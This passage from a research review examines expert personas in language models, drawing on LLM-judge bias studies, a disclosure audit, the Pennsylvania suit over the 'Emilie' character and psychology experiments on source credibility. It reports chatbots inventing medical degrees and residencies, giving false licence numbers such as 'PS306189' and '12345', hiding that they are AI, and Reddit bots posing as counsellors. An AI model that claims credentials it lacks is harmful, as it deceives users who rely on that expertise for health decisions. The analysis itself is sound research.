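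Formatting had a larger effect. When the content was the same, four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings, bullet points and bold type over plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A persona that makes a model organise its answers like a consultant's report could therefore raise their ratings without adding any facts.

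Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and found almost no link between length and verdict in any of them. They used ordinary pairs of answers and a single set of comparison instructions. Their result makes it less likely that Claude Haiku 4.5 simply favors long answers. Length could still have raised the depth scores, since being told to score depth may lead a judge to look for detail.

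An expert role can also lead judges to prefer a model's answers without making them much longer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ended their prompts with either "You are a world-class essayist" or "You are a skilled essayist", and did the same for translators and two other kinds of writer. They tested seven fairly recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Excluding ties, a blind panel of LLM judges preferred the world-class version in 61% of all comparisons and 74% of essay comparisons. The 54% preference in translation could be due to chance. The number of rare words in the essays was the only measured feature that clearly increased and that the judges also favoured.

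Rare words are a good example of expert style, although the researchers suspect that many small changes added up. Telling the models to try harder, without changing their role, worked even better and won 77% of comparisons against an ordinary prompt. "World-class" may work partly as a request for more effort. Zhou and Ackerman did not check whether the expert persona or the request for more effort made the answers more accurate.

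An experimenter can control for length by asking for the same number of words with and without the persona, or by adding a condition in which the model gets no role but has to write a long, detailed answer. A comparison without length controls is still needed, because a persona can make an answer both longer and better. For example, a cardiologist persona might lead the model to add a correct warning about chest pain, which a strict word limit might remove. Running both comparisons shows the persona's effect in practice and how much of it remains when extra length can't raise the ratings.

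### Medical personas in emergencies and in primary care

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had a set of correct answers, which Xiao and colleagues lacked. They gave five medical language models 1,466 cases of suspected stroke or mini-stroke from an emergency department, and 201 cases with more routine symptoms. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. A one-sentence system prompt cast the model as an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant, and the baseline had no persona.

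The medical personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases, but often lowered it by about 10 points in the primary-care cases.

The gain is far larger than anything in the Wharton study, but it need not mean better medical judgement. The medical personas also made the models recommend emergency care more often, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. Suppose, to simplify, that every suspected stroke needs emergency care and no routine case does. A persona that sends 20 more patients in every 100 to hospital, regardless of condition, would then gain 20 points of accuracy on suspected strokes and lose up to 20 on routine cases. The results fit well with Abdullahi and colleagues' description of personas as "behavioral priors", meaning leanings that a model applies to every case.

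Three LLM judges, GPT-5 and two of the medical models from the study, then ranked the reasoning that the larger models had written under each persona. In the emergency cases, they ranked the reasoning written under medical personas above the rest. In primary care, this preference shrank or disappeared.

The ratings tracked accuracy only loosely. In primary care, where the medical personas lost accuracy, the judges on the whole stopped favouring them. If accuracy had driven the rankings, the judges should have ranked them unfavourably.

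The judges may not have been responding to accuracy at all. They were told to rank the reasoning for clarity, coherence and thoroughness, and not to use or infer the correct answer. Both medical roles were emergency staff, whose reasoning may seem to suit a suspected stroke better than a minor complaint. The judges also agreed on individual cases little more often than chance would predict (kappa between 0 and 0.1), so their preference shows up only in the averages.

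As a human check, three clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which persona had produced each one. Two were attending physicians with more than ten years' experience, one had recently graduated, and all three were co-authors of the paper. They judged 50 pairs of triage answers on the quality of their reasoning and 50 pairs of replies to patients' risky questions on safety, and rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100.

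| Clinicians' confidence | Preferred the medical persona's reasoning | Preferred the medical persona on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| 70 or more | 65.5% | 83.0% |

These figures support medical personas less strongly than they appear to, even on safety, because of how the researchers chose the pairs. They used only pairs in which all three LLM judges had agreed on a favourite, and the favourite was a medical persona in 25 pairs and not in the other 25. A clinician who always agreed with the judges would therefore have chosen the medical persona in exactly half the pairs.

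On safety, the clinicians chose it far more often than that. Either they often overruled the judges in its favour, or they were confident mainly about pairs in which the judges had also favoured it. Abdullahi and colleagues take the result as validating the LLM judges on safety, but the percentages don't show how often clinicians and judges agreed. The pairs were also unusual because the judges disagreed about most cases, so the clinicians' preference might be weaker in a random sample.

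The paper reports that the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses on reasoning quality. Taken literally, this would leave about six confident responses out of 149, and six responses cannot be split to give the 59.2% in the table. The 95.9% may instead be the share of cases in which at least one of the three clinicians was unsure. Either way, experienced doctors found it hard to tell which persona had reasoned better. They agreed moderately well on safety (a kappa of 0.43), but that number is based on only 16 responses.

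### Which answers gained

In the invented example, the persona's answers received an average rating of 7.4, higher than the 6.8 predicted from their accuracy. A gap like this shows that the ratings can't replace an accuracy test. Someone who chose between the two prompts by rating alone would have picked the less accurate one.

A higher average rating under an expert persona doesn't show whether right or wrong answers gained the points, just as a total of accepted answers doesn't show how many of them were wrong. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and without the persona a rater gives right answers 8 and wrong answers 5, for an average of 6.8. The average would rise to 7.4 if the rater raised only the right answers, to 9, or only the wrong answers, to 6.5. Only in the second case could the rater end up accepting more wrong answers, so researchers have to report the ratings of right and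 wrong answers separately.

None of the three studies compares rated quality with accuracy under an expert persona. The wrong answers behind the fall in MMLU accuracy were multiple-choice letters that no judge saw, and Xiao and colleagues can't tell which of their answers were wrong. Abdullahi and colleagues come closest, because they have both the correct decision and the judges' rankings for the same triage cases. They could count how often the judges ranked a wrong decision first. That still wouldn't show that a judge had accepted the decision, because if every persona sends a stroke patient home, one of those wrong decisions has to rank first.

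## Checking what a model claims about its own training and credentials

Even experienced clinicians found it hard to judge which medical persona had reasoned better. A model's claims about its own background are much easier to check, because no language model has attended medical school or completed a residency.

### How to run the audit

An audit should test the product people use, with its role prompt in place, because a model that describes itself truthfully without a role may not do so with one. The auditor starts many new conversations and asks questions a patient or client might ask, such as "How did you learn this?" or "Are you licensed in this state?"

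Someone then codes every answer for whether it says it comes from an AI and whether it claims training, a licence or experience the model doesn't have. Here are four invented replies to "How did you learn to treat nosebleeds?"

| | Invents no credentials | Invents credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI | I'm an AI model, and I learned about them from medical texts. | I'm an AI model, but I saw plenty of them on my night shifts in the emergency department. |
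| Doesn't say it is an AI | The standard advice comes from first-aid guidelines. | I trained in emergency medicine and have treated hundreds of them. |

An auditor who checked only whether a reply discloses that it came from an AI would approve the one about night shifts, which does, and object to the one that cites first-aid guidelines, even though it invents nothing.

It also helps to note which details came from the role prompt. If the prompt mentions 25 years of experience and the model repeats it, the developer wrote the falsehood and can delete it. If the model adds a residency and a licence number that weren't in the prompt, editing the prompt may not be enough. Licence numbers are the easiest claims to check, because the licensing board knows which ones are valid.

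### Sixteen models on where their knowledge came from

Diep (2026), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, carried out the disclosure half of such an audit on sixteen open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. The study tested each model with four role prompts (neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner and classical musician) and two neutral conditions (an empty system prompt and one that described the model as an AI assistant).

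Each model answered the same four questions in 50 conversations under each of the six conditions, for a total of 19,200 answers across all models. The questions were how the model had acquired its expertise, where its ability to reason came from, what its limitations were, and how it knew that its explanations of itself were true. None of them asked directly whether it was an AI.

An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checked each answer separately for any acknowledgement of being an AI. A mention of training data or a denial of personal experience counted, but "As medical professionals, we..." did not. If an answer contained both an acknowledgement and talk in character, the judge had to count it as disclosure.

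In the neutral conditions, 99.8% to 99.9% of answers disclosed that they came from an AI. Under the professional personas, the average was 36.2%, and the rate fell in every model.

| Persona | First question | Fourth question | All four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 80.0% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 42.7% | 26.5% |
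| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 36.8% | 24.0% |

The first column matters most for a user who asks only once how the "expert" acquired its expertise. Apart from the financial advisor, the personas almost never mentioned being an AI at that point. Disclosure was much more common by the fourth question, but the audit can't show why. That question asks about the model's "cognition", which may prompt an answer about how AI works, but the three earlier answers may also have had an effect.

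Disclosure rates could differ widely between personas within a single model. Gemma-3-4B's rate was 69 percentage points lower as a neurosurgeon than as a financial advisor, so a developer who had tested only the financial advisor would have greatly overestimated how often the neurosurgeon disclosed.

These differences may have little to do with the professions themselves. Diep tested only one wording per persona, and the wordings differ in more than the profession. The neurosurgeon is "renowned" and has 25 years of experience at top medical centers, while the financial advisor has helped hundreds of clients. A neurosurgeon persona with more modest credentials might have disclosed more often.

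Larger models did not reliably disclose being an AI more often. Average disclosure under the professional personas ranged from 2.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but the correlation between size and disclosure across the sixteen models was weak (0.24) and could easily be chance. When Diep predicted disclosure statistically, adding each model's size improved the fit by 0.012, while adding which model it was improved it by 0.380, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

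Comparisons between related models also suggest that a model's size does not reliably predict how often it discloses. Llama-3.3-70B is almost nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B but disclosed in 4.0% of answers, hardly more than the smaller model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the same size, but R1, a reasoning model, disclosed less often, in only 17.6% of answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B also disclosed far less than the ordinary version (24.4% against 73.0%). Reasoning alone does not explain the low rates, because OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models are also reasoning models and disclosed in 64.6% and 70.4% of answers.

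### How far to trust the 36%

To check the judge, Diep labelled 200 answers without seeing its verdicts. Some later dropped out of the data because the stored text included the models' hidden reasoning. On the remaining 177, Diep and the judge agreed 94.9% of the time (kappa 0.90). That agreement is high, but Diep also wrote the judge's instructions, so it mainly shows that the judge applied Diep's rule as intended, and a second person might label some answers differently.

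In most of the disagreements, the judge saw disclosure and Diep did not. In the original sample of 200, this happened in 7 of the 87 answers in which Diep saw none, or about 8%. If the judge made that mistake equally often in every condition, false positives alone would have pushed the neurosurgeon's disclosure rate on the first question above the observed 3.8%. The error rate must therefore vary between conditions, but the sample is too small to show how. Still, errors of this size could not explain a fall from nearly 100% to 36%.

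The more important limit is that every professional prompt gave the model a human biography. A model told that it has 25 years of surgical experience is following the prompt when it talks about them. Many role prompts give much less detail, like the "expert in math" in *Principled Personas*, and this audit doesn't show how often a model would invent a career to go with one of those. The models were also able to disclose in character despite the low rate, since many more did so when Diep added an instruction to answer honestly about their "true nature".

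Diep did not count fabrications separately, so the audit gives examples of invented credentials but not how often they occur. The 64% of answers counted as non-disclosure may include some that make no false claim, such as an answer that discusses the limits of surgery in general terms. Some of the 36% counted as disclosure may contain invented careers, because the judge included mixed answers in that group.

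When Llama 4 Scout, in the role of a neurosurgeon, was asked how it had acquired its expertise, it described a medical degree, a six-year residency, several fellowships and thousands of operations. The prompt had mentioned 25 years of experience and top medical centers, and the model added the rest. Later in the conversation it admitted only human limitations. In 49 of the model's 50 conversations in that role, none of its four answers disclosed that it was an AI. By contrast, Qwen3-235B, in the role of a financial advisor, began 47 of 50 conversations by denying that it was a human advisor, and in those conversations it disclosed that it was an AI in every answer.

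### False licence numbers in public products

Diep's prompts were written for an experiment. On Character.AI, members of the public write personas that other users can talk to. Pennsylvania sued the company behind the service, Character Technologies, in the state's Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes something much like an audit by one of the department's investigators. He searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the character that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated, and it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it allegedly answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

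He then asked about its credentials. According to the complaint, the character said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in Britain. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times. That figure doesn't show how many people used the character or how many of them took it for a doctor.

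Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the defence is that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), still described the case as live on 25 June, and there appears to have been no ruling since, so the account of "Emilie" remains an allegation.

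Chatbots from several companies behave this way. In June, White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported a similar check by the newsroom Spotlight PA. The newsroom listed ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose or created a doctor character, described symptoms, and asked for a diagnosis and credentials. Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number "12345".

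When Spotlight PA tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under the same circumstances, none of them claimed to be licensed. This is encouraging, particularly because Diep tested no closed models, but Spotlight PA did not report how many times it tried each one. The result also applies only to the ordinary consumer products. A company that builds a service on one of these models with its own role prompt would have to test that separately.

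On Replika, the character at first said that it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. A user who types that instruction knows that the persona came from it, but someone who finds "Emilie" by searching for "psychiatry" has only the profile, the disclaimer and the character's own answers to go on.

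Kindroid told White that a character set up as a physician produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a patient history, and that the model can't consult the state's register. That is probably accurate, but people ask for a licence number to check a doctor's credentials, and here the model responds with another false one. Replika said that it had never offered itself as a medical triage service. The other three companies didn't answer Spotlight PA's questions about safeguards.

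### What the law forbids

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits an AI system from claiming a licence, rather than from doing a licensed professional's work. The governor approved it on 11 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California already banned unlicensed people from using certain titles, letters and phrases that suggest a health licence. The new law extends those bans to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. It also bans any term, letter or phrase that "indicates or implies" that the system's advice comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license or certificate". Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession can go to court for an injunction.

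A health chatbot that writes "As a physician, I advise you to tilt your head back" would seem to clearly violate this wording, even if the advice were right. "I am an AI doctor" is less clear because it doesn't imply a human author, though it might still break one of the older rules about titles.

It is less clear whether the law covers expert style. The statute doesn't mention technical vocabulary, but the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists "clinical terminology" as something that could lead consumers to believe an AI system is a licensed professional. That is a regulator's interpretation, and a court seems unlikely to treat the word "epistaxis" by itself as an implied licence. The law also covers only health care professions, so a different rule would have to prohibit a model from posing as a tax lawyer or financial advisor.

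Delaware has gone further on titles. According to Cooley, its 2026 law (House Bill 191) prohibits any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "registered nurse" or "doctor". That wording also appears to cover an AI that calls itself a doctor.

Pennsylvania is relying on its Medical Practice Act, which was not written for chatbots. The act prohibits practising medicine without a licence, claiming to practise it, or presenting oneself as authorized to do so, through a title or otherwise. The state does not have to show that anyone was injured, so it doesn't need to prove that a user believed "Emilie". It may, however, have to persuade the court that a company is responsible for what a user-created character claims.

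Disclaimers may not protect companies from liability either. Cooley advises companies to restrict what their models can say instead of relying on disclaimers alone, and warns that a disclaimer may be used as evidence that the company knew the law. In May 2026, the New York Senate passed a bill, S7263A, that would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval when Dechert wrote about it.

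Bans on AI therapy address what the system does. Dechert names Nevada and Illinois among the states that restrict AI from providing mental and behavioral health services. A chatbot that states in every message that it is an AI could still break such a law by treating someone's depression, even though it makes no false claim about credentials. If a chatbot says "as a physician" while giving advice on a nosebleed, it has claimed a credential without offering therapy. Delaware's statute covers both the claim and the service, since it also bars AI systems from practising medicine.

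## Measuring how people respond to signs of expertise

Pennsylvania's case against "Emilie" doesn't show whether users would have trusted the same advice less if the character hadn't claimed to have a licence. Psychologists were running experiments on this kind of question long before chatbots existed.

### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article had a version arguing yes and a version arguing no, and either version could carry the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted. For the submarine article, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy beforehand, and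 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% had rated trustworthy.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading, straight afterwards, and again four weeks later. The table shows the net change straight after reading for the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Net change is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the share in which a student moved away.

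| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines without a prescription | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The source's name changed what students accepted but had little effect on how well they answered factual questions about the articles. They answered 84.0% correctly when the source was one most students trusted, and 81.5% when it was not. The name also affected how they judged the reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when it came from a trusted source, compared with 51% when the source was distrusted.

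Four weeks later, the gap in opinions had disappeared. Net change had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones, probably because students no longer connected the argument with its author. A rater who scores an answer within a minute of reading it still remembers who wrote it.

The study is weaker evidence about expert personas than its fame suggests. American students in 1951 presumably distrusted *Pravda* more for its motives than for its ignorance of submarines, so the experiment doesn't separate expertise from honesty. Every article also had a source, so the 16-point gap could come from trusted names adding credibility or from distrusted names removing it. Hovland and Weiss thought it was mainly the latter. One of the two submarine articles must have reached the wrong conclusion, but the results combine both versions, so they can't show whether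 Oppenheimer's name helped the wrong one.

### An actor with nothing to say

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory in medical education. They introduced him to audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists and other professionals as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. Ware and Williams (1974) report in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* that the three had coached him to use double talk, invented words and contradictory statements.

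The magazine *Significance* reports that 100% of listeners said the lecturer had stimulated their thinking and 90% said he had organised the material well, although these figures may describe only one of the three audiences. According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, no listener recognised the lecture as a hoax.

The lecture experiment had no comparison group, although people often cite it as proof that a title and a confident manner can pass off nonsense as knowledge. Every audience got the title, the jokes and the nonsense together, so nobody can say how much the title contributed. The questionnaire took only yes-or-no answers, and people tend to agree with questionnaire items. The researchers neither tested the listeners nor asked whether they had learned anything, yet concluded that they had an illusion of having learned. Ware, one of the three researchers, acknowledged this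 a year later.

Ware and Williams then ran a better experiment with the same actor. He recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, covering 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, once with warmth and humour and once flatly for each amount of content. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

| Delivery | Measure | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
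| Lively | Average rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Lively | Test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | Average rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Flat | Test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, removing most of the content lowered the lecturer's rating by 14 points. When it was lively, the same cut lowered the rating by only 4 points, which could be chance, even though the students' test scores fell by 3. The lively delivery seems to have made the ratings less sensitive to content. Knight reports that the same two researchers later ran an experiment in which some students knew in advance that there would be a test, and again found that ratings of lively lectures didn't reflect what students had learned.

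Some of the ratings were deserved, though, because students learned more from the lively lectures. Those who saw the lively lecture with the least content did exactly as well on the test as those who saw the flat lecture with the most, so a rater who preferred the lively one was not obviously fooled.

Nobody introduced the lecturer in this experiment, so a title could not have influenced the ratings. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, tested the effect of a title by showing students the original video, in one variation without the introduction that presented Dr. Fox as a world expert. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, writes that students who saw the video without the introduction still rated him favourably. So did graduate students who had already studied game theory, and students whom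 the researchers had warned about the tendency to agree.

But when Peer and Babad asked whether the students had learned anything, almost all said no. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

The result is only partly reassuring about expert personas, because the students could tell that they had learned nothing but said so only when asked. A thumbs-up button in a chat window is closer to the original satisfaction questionnaire, so a model could earn good ratings for a manner that impresses people without convincing them.

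### Doctors, nurses and chatbots

In *Towards more trusted virtual physicians*, Jin and Eastin (2025) gave a healthcare chatbot design cues that suggested a doctor, a layperson or a machine. Participants credited the doctor-like and machine-like versions with more expertise than the layperson-like one, but the difference was significant only among those who perceived a high threat. Greater perceived expertise increased trust in the health information. The doctor-like cues raised privacy concerns when perceived threat was low and reduced them when it was high.

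In this experiment, the doctor persona beat the layperson persona, but so did a chatbot that presented itself as a chatbot. Most companies would realistically be choosing between the doctor persona and a plain chatbot, so the doctor's advantage over the layperson doesn't show that they would gain anything by using the doctor persona.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults three conversations in which a fictional person asks for advice about eating eggs when you have high cholesterol, chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The adviser was labelled as a human nurse answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

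| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the person should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover only the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations.

The human nurse scored higher than both AI sources on every measure. The largest gap was in competence, where the human nurse scored 0.58 standard deviations above the AI nurse. If one person from each of these two groups were picked at random, the one who had read about the human nurse would give the higher competence score about two times in three.

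Advice from the "AI nurse" scored 0.08 points lower for credibility than advice from ChatGPT, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so any benefit from the specialist label was probably very small. Landrum and colleagues had expected people to treat the label as a sign of expertise. They suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from being familiar, and that people might have noticed the specialisation more if they had seen both sources side by side. Comparing an AI nurse with an unknown general chatbot would remove familiarity as a possible explanation.

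The average may hide a difference between audiences. People who were more sceptical of medicine, for example because they thought they understood their own health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not ChatGPT. The correlation is weak and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that an expert label on an AI might appeal most to people who distrust human experts.

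The same experiment tested how much the content of advice affects its credibility. Half the participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The other half read surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Both kinds were accurate, but the surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility, and 0.48 points lower in the chest-pain case.

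Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. Their results support this for ratings of whether the person should take the advice, which fell by 0.28 points when the advice was surprising and by 0.16 when an AI nurse replaced the human nurse. For credibility ratings, however, the two effects were about the same size.

Participants rated accurate advice lower because it surprised them, and they might rate a wrong answer higher because it matches what they expect. Many people probably think tilting the head back is the natural way to stop a nosebleed, so they may find that wrong answer more credible whether or not it is presented as a physician's.

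The two experiments had different results on the effect of danger. Jin and Eastin found that the doctor-like cues raised perceived expertise only when perceived threat was high, but in the nurse experiment the source made about the same difference for chest pain as for diet. This may be because participants in the nurse experiment were reading about somebody else's chest pain.

Wording can also make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Metzger and colleagues (2024) compared an authoritative style with a disclaimer about the chatbot's limitations. The authoritative style raised trust, but the disclaimer made no difference. A chatbot that people trusted more was also more persuasive. An authoritative style differs slightly from an expert one, since a chatbot can sound confident in everyday words.

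### What an AI label costs

Several experiments have found that people rate advice lower when they think an AI wrote it. *Little Trust in Dr. ChatGPT* (Bartsch, 2024) describes one by Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde, published in *Nature Medicine*. More than 2,000 people read identical medical advice labelled as coming from a chatbot, a doctor, or a doctor working with an AI. Those who thought it came from a chatbot rated it less reliable and less empathetic than those who thought it came from a doctor, and they were less willing to follow it. Advice attributed to a doctor working with an AI also scored lower than advice attributed to a doctor alone. The labels hardly affected how easy people found the advice to understand.

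In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl first asked whether people prefer experts' arguments even without a label. In their first study, 294 people in Germany rated eight arguments for flu vaccination, four from ChatGPT and four from German health institutions. Participants rated the experts' arguments as stronger and more correct. The advantage came mainly from two of the four topics. On the other two, participants rated ChatGPT's arguments as slightly more correct, but those differences could be due to chance.

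The experts' arguments also tended to be longer and more descriptive, with more complicated sentences. This style could explain part of the preference, but so could better arguments, and the study can't separate the two. The arguments came from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

The second study kept the text constant. A new group of 1,029 people read one of the experts' arguments, which was either unlabelled or attributed to ChatGPT, Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination, or the committee with ChatGPT's help. On a five-point scale of argument strength, the argument scored 0.40 points higher with the committee's label than with ChatGPT's, and 0.22 points higher with no label than with ChatGPT's. The 0.18-point difference between the committee's label and no label could be due to chance.

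On this measure, the AI label clearly lowered ratings compared with no label, but it is uncertain whether the expert label raised them. Hovland and Weiss lacked this comparison. Beckmann and colleagues report that the expert label raised perceived correctness, but they print the same difference, 0.40, for expert against AI, expert against no label, and no label against AI. If the last two figures were right, the first would be 0.80, so the size of the effect is unclear.

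The committee lost credibility by involving ChatGPT. Ratings under the joint label were 0.25 points lower for strength and 0.43 points lower for correctness than under the committee's label alone, and they were not significantly higher than under ChatGPT's label alone. The committee's label raised ratings more among people who trusted the committee. A model that claims to be a physician may likewise gain the most credibility among people who trust physicians.

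In a German experiment with 1,059 participants, people similarly preferred a human expert to a chatbot as a source on nanoparticles in sunscreen. They rated the source's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 when the information came from a human scientist and 5.11 when identical information came from a chatbot. They also considered the scientist more objective, although the researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more because they might think of machines as objective.

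These results compare a human expert with a machine that people know to be a machine, so they don't show that people are too wary of AI for an expert persona to mislead them. An answer that begins "As a physician" and never mentions AI may avoid the penalty for being an AI. In Diep's audit, professional personas made models much less likely to disclose that they were AI. If readers believe the claim, the persona could gain roughly the advantage that the human nurse had over the AI nurse. If they know they are talking to a chatbot, the results for the "AI nurse" suggest that the persona would gain little. This is a guess, because none of these label experiments tested a claim made inside the answer.

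### Bots posing as counsellors on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts make claims of expertise to people who thought they were talking to humans. From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some of the accounts posed as counsellors.

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the bots earned deltas for 9% to 18% of their comments, depending on the condition, compared with 3% for human commenters. The experiment can't show whether the false identities contributed to that lead, because the researchers randomised how the bots wrote but not the identities they claimed. One group of comments used only the post, another also used personal details inferred from the poster's history, and a third came from a model trained on comments that had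 earned deltas.

A fair test would randomly include or omit the words "as a counsellor" in otherwise identical comments. In the actual experiment, the claim could have coincided with other things that earn deltas. For example, if the bots claimed to be counsellors mainly on posts about relationships, and people who write such posts change their minds more easily, those comments would earn more deltas even if nobody cared about the claimed profession.

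The way the researchers chose the comments adds another difficulty. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and an LLM judge picked the winner, whereas the human comparison included ordinary, unselected comments. If the judge selected for both claims of experience and good arguments, the winners would often contain both. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061.

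Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only persuasion. A delta shows that someone reconsidered an opinion, and people can award one for a false argument.

### Right advice, wrong advice and the task people had

Landrum and colleagues used only accurate advice, and the labelled argument in Beckmann and colleagues' study came from real experts. People would have benefited if a label had made them trust this material more. To learn whether a persona misleads people, an experimenter has to vary both the persona and whether the answer is correct.

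An older design in persuasion research tests whether a source's expertise makes people overlook bad reasoning. In a version described by the video journal JoVE, students hear a recorded message in favour of a change in university policy. The experimenter varies whether the source is an expert, whether the arguments rest on statistics or anecdotes, and whether the change would happen next year or in ten years. Overlooking bad reasoning is related to accepting a wrong answer but different, because a weak argument can support a correct conclusion.

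Three studies from 2026 use wrong statements or misleading advice from chatbots, and each has part of the necessary design.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth rather than its expertise, but it analysed the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were correct more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The researchers measured trust instead of assigning it, so something else about the trusting participants could explain the pattern. If an expert persona raises trust in the same way, it would make people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

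In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a friendly chatbot made a false statement about health or nutrition. A web page, the chatbot itself or a second chatbot with "Dr." in its name then corrected the statement. This design can test whether the title "Dr." makes a correction more effective, but not whether people would believe a "Dr." who was wrong, because the expert chatbot only gave the correction. A fourth group in which the "Dr." chatbot made the false statement would test that.

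*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has the most suitable design for measuring this. One of its experiments varied both the type of adviser and whether the adviser was helpful. Participants answered each question before and after the conversation, so researchers can count how often an adviser talked someone out of a right answer. Participants also reported how much they had studied subjects such as physics and logic, and whether they had looked anything up. To test personas this way, the two types of adviser would have to be the same model with and without claimed expertise.

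Most participants in the label experiments were unlike the users and raters whose judgments are used to train models. In the nurse experiment, participants read somebody else's conversation and gave an opinion. They had no health problem of their own at stake, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes. Hovland and Weiss told their students to read as they would read their favourite newspaper. The Reddit posters were real users, but they were defending opinions, not looking for facts.

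A paid crowd worker, by contrast, has to judge the answers and may have time to search the web. A worker who looked up nosebleeds would find out which answer was wrong, whoever had signed it, so checking should weaken a persona's influence. The persona may keep more of its influence on questions the worker can't check. Experts aren't necessarily indifferent to a persona either. In *The Persona Paradox*, clinicians often preferred the medical persona's answers on safety without knowing which answers it had written, although the answers differed in content.

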